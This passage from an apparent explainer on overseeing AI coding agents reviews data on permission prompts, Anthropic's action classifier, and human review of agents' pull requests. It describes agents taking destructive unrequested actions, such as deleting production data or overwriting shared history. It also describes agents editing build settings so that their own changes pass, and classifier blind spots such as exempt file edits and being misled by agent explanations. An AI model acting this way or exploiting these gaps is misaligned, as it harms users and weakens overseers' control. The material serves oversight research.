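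Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But people most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17 per cent), so the higher rate may have little to do with danger. Someone watching also can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, like the one at PocketOS. Such actions are rare, but in a sample of almost a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, Claude classified about 8,000 (0.8 per cent) as irreversible.

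### People and software judging the same commands

For the experiment, Anthropic hired professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.) Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier, a language model that can approve or block actions in place of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

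| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later figure may also overrepresent testers who clicked through quickly, because they would have reached 50 prompts sooner. In the earlier review-threshold example, reviewing a routine change was worth $40 if the reviewer caught 40 per cent of harmful changes. It would be worth $13.60 at the testers' average rate and about $5 at their rate after 50 prompts.

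An engineer working on the hospital's own database might be more careful than a tester with nothing to lose. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and a plausible mistake could be harder to spot. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Software that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, and Anthropic gave no false alarm rates for this experiment, so the table doesn't show how often a reviewer would block safe commands.

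### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic has reported both kinds of error from other tests. The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
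| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If an agent took 100,000 actions and 100 of them were dangerous, then at these rates the first stage alone would catch 93 dangerous actions but block about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch 83 and block about 400 harmless ones. Developers would probably switch off a system that raised 8,500 false alarms, so missing ten more dangerous actions may be a reasonable trade-off. However, the 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

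In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81 per cent of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

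Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different tasks. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But real requests are often vague, and the exemption for file edits matters however accurate the classifier is. If the hospital's settings file were in the agent's project folder, the agent could change the connection limit without a check, although restarting the database would still trigger one. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them later through version control, so how well the exemption works depends partly on whether anyone reviews them.

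### Who looks at agents' pull requests

Merge rates are poor evidence of review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests from agents, reports that developers merged 82.59 per cent of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 43.04 per cent of those from GitHub Copilot. A rejection does not necessarily mean that the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7 per cent of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 pull requests that researchers inspected by hand, also warns against judging agents by merges and rejections alone.

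A merge also does not mean that somebody checked the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Software may have reviewed some of them, since an earlier comparison summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that bots review agents' pull requests more often than they review people's. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.51 per cent of agents' merged pull requests were merged by whoever submitted them, compared with 57.63 per cent of people's. A developer may well have read an agent's work before submitting it, but an auditor could not tell whether they had.

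Review is especially important for build and deployment settings, because they control the tests that later changes must pass. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 for changes to both application code and these settings. Fewer than 5 per cent of the agents' pull requests changed both. Depending on the dataset, between 43.1 and 56.2 per cent of those were merged without review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. When people reviewed them, the median wait was about 13 hours longer than for similar changes to application code alone.

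Even among contributors without permission to merge code themselves, the odds of human review were 63.7 per cent lower for agents than for people. If humans reviewed 73 per cent of people's changes, for example, they would review about 50 per cent of agents' changes. This comparison relies on the smaller of the two datasets, which contains fewer than 120 agent changes of this kind.

Automated tests may not make up for the missing reviews. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) covers 99,930 automated runs, of which 75.59 per cent succeeded when agents had changed build and deployment settings and 74.87 per cent when they had not. Ghaleb concludes that these changes are as reliable as changes to ordinary code. But an agent that edits the build settings can also change what counts as a successful build, which Soualhi and Suleiman call "a circular verification failure". The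 hospital should therefore judge such a change by the tests that were in force before the agent made it.

### When reviewers know that an agent wrote the change

In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests to files that define servers, networks and permissions. They found that some developers submitted an agent's work openly and others submitted it under their own names. The researchers identified the undisclosed agents from traces in the commits.

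Maintainers merged 87.4 per cent of the undisclosed agents' pull requests and 78.9 per cent of people's. Within the same repository, however, they merged the undisclosed agents' work 4.0 percentage points less often than people's. The undisclosed agents' overall rate was presumably higher because developers used them more in repositories whose maintainers merge nearly everything. Disclosed agents did worse, with a merge rate 8.4 points below people's for the same type of change in the same repository.

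Maintainers may examine a change more strictly when they know that an agent made it, or developers may put more work into code under their own name. This study can't separate the two explanations. One measure of quality showed almost no difference between agents and people. In 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests, 10.4 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 10.3 per cent of the people's introduced a configuration pattern associated with waste or difficult maintenance.

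### Faults that reviewers let through

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days to see whether a later pull request repaired a fault in them. In a period when they could compare the two groups, 3.68 per cent of agents' changes and 2.34 per cent of people's needed a repair, a small absolute difference of about one extra repair for every 75 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. The agent that made the original change submitted 69.6 per cent of the repairs to agents' changes.

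Kraishan found that developers reversed Codex's pull requests about half as often as those written by people. This need not conflict with the previous finding, because a team can repair a change without reversing it. Neither measure counts faults that nobody has noticed.

At the time of merging, agent changes that would later need repair looked much like the others, except that they tended to contain more commits. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. A reviewer with little time could start with the pull requests that have the most commits.

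Duplicated code is another fault that reviewers may overlook. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each new function with the functions already in a project and scored the pull request by its closest match. Agents averaged 0.287 and people 0.153, a ratio of 1.87. The score measures similarity, so the ratio does not show how much more duplicate code agents wrote. The comparison covers 617 pull requests in one repository.

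In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments on the agents' code contained less anger and disgust than their comments on people's code. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less watchful. That may be right, but a polite comment can still point out a serious fault, and people may see no reason to be angry with software. The program that scored the comments was also trained on general English, so it may have misread technical discussion. Counting how often reviewers asked for duplicate code to be removed would be a better test of their watchfulness.

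### Changes to agents' instructions

A project's instruction files can affect every later change an agent makes. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study of how developers edit these files. It has no results yet, but it summarises earlier research on 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories. In that research, developers made small, gradual edits, mostly about what the software should do, and rarely specified qualities such as security or speed. The files had more than 10,000 commits in total, an average of over four per file.

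Madatha, by contrast, found that developers had never revised 58 per cent of agents' configuration files. The samples differ, and an average of four edits could come from a minority of files that people edit often.

Voria and colleagues intend to reconstruct the instructions in force at each commit so they can classify the edits and check whether the agents' later code becomes simpler or needs fewer corrections. The study can show only an association, since a project that is already going badly may prompt teams to rewrite the instructions.

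### What developers say they check

Developers describe themselves as more careful than these records suggest. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*. Of these, 89.8 per cent said they always or often verified AI-generated code. Manual review was the most common method, used by 78.1 per cent.

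Their answers about development in general were less reassuring, with 63.5 per cent agreeing that developers may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing and 47.4 per cent reporting a decline in the quality of code review. One respondent had released AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. Another developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still had not opened every file. At 500 lines an hour, reading every line once would take 130 hours, or more than three working weeks.

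The survey does not directly contradict the pull-request studies. The respondents were volunteers in one country, and a developer who reads code before submitting it may leave no record. "Verify" could mean anything from reading the code closely to running the program once. But an organisation that relies on review should not accept the survey answers as evidence that reviews take place. It could ask reviewers to record which files they opened and which tests they ran, then compare a sample of these records with the system's logs.

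### Reviewers that share the agent's errors

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands but only six (5.2 per cent) of the 116 that the classifier missed. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. Adding the person's decision to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

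Two copies of one model are likely to have even more errors in common. They learned from the same data, so they may misread a request in the same way. If an agent takes "clean up old branches" to include other people's branches, a reviewer running on the same model may do so too. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) accordingly treats a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) as an independent second opinion only under a condition that readers are unlikely to have met.

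Using models from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it. Barrak and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 classify why pull requests had failed, and the two models agreed in 93 per cent of cases. A human check showed that both had labelled most rejections by maintainers as "unclear", including many on which they agreed. Agreement between two models is therefore not enough to show that a change is safe.

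An agent's description of its work can also mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic showed its classifier the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, the classifier became worse at judging dangerous actions. Anthropic now gives it only the user's messages and the agent's commands. People may be misled in the same way, so the hospital's approvers should look at the exact edit and the systems it affects before they read the agent's reasons for it.

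### The case for automated review

A reviewer that misses some of the same mistakes as the agent can still catch others, and software can check every action when people would check only a few. In the experiment, the classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. Its false alarms may also cause fairly little disruption, because the agent often finds a safer way to do the task after a block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent can't keep trying indefinitely.

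Data from real use agree with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones. Users also chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference is weaker evidence than the experiment.

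The classifier's value depends on how carefully people would otherwise review the agent's actions. A classifier that misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions is a large improvement for a user who has switched off the prompts, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could be a step backwards for one who reads every command carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The hospital could let software check all 400 of its agents' daily changes and send the 20 most consequential to a person, who would then face far fewer prompts than the testers who had stopped noticing the dangerous ones.
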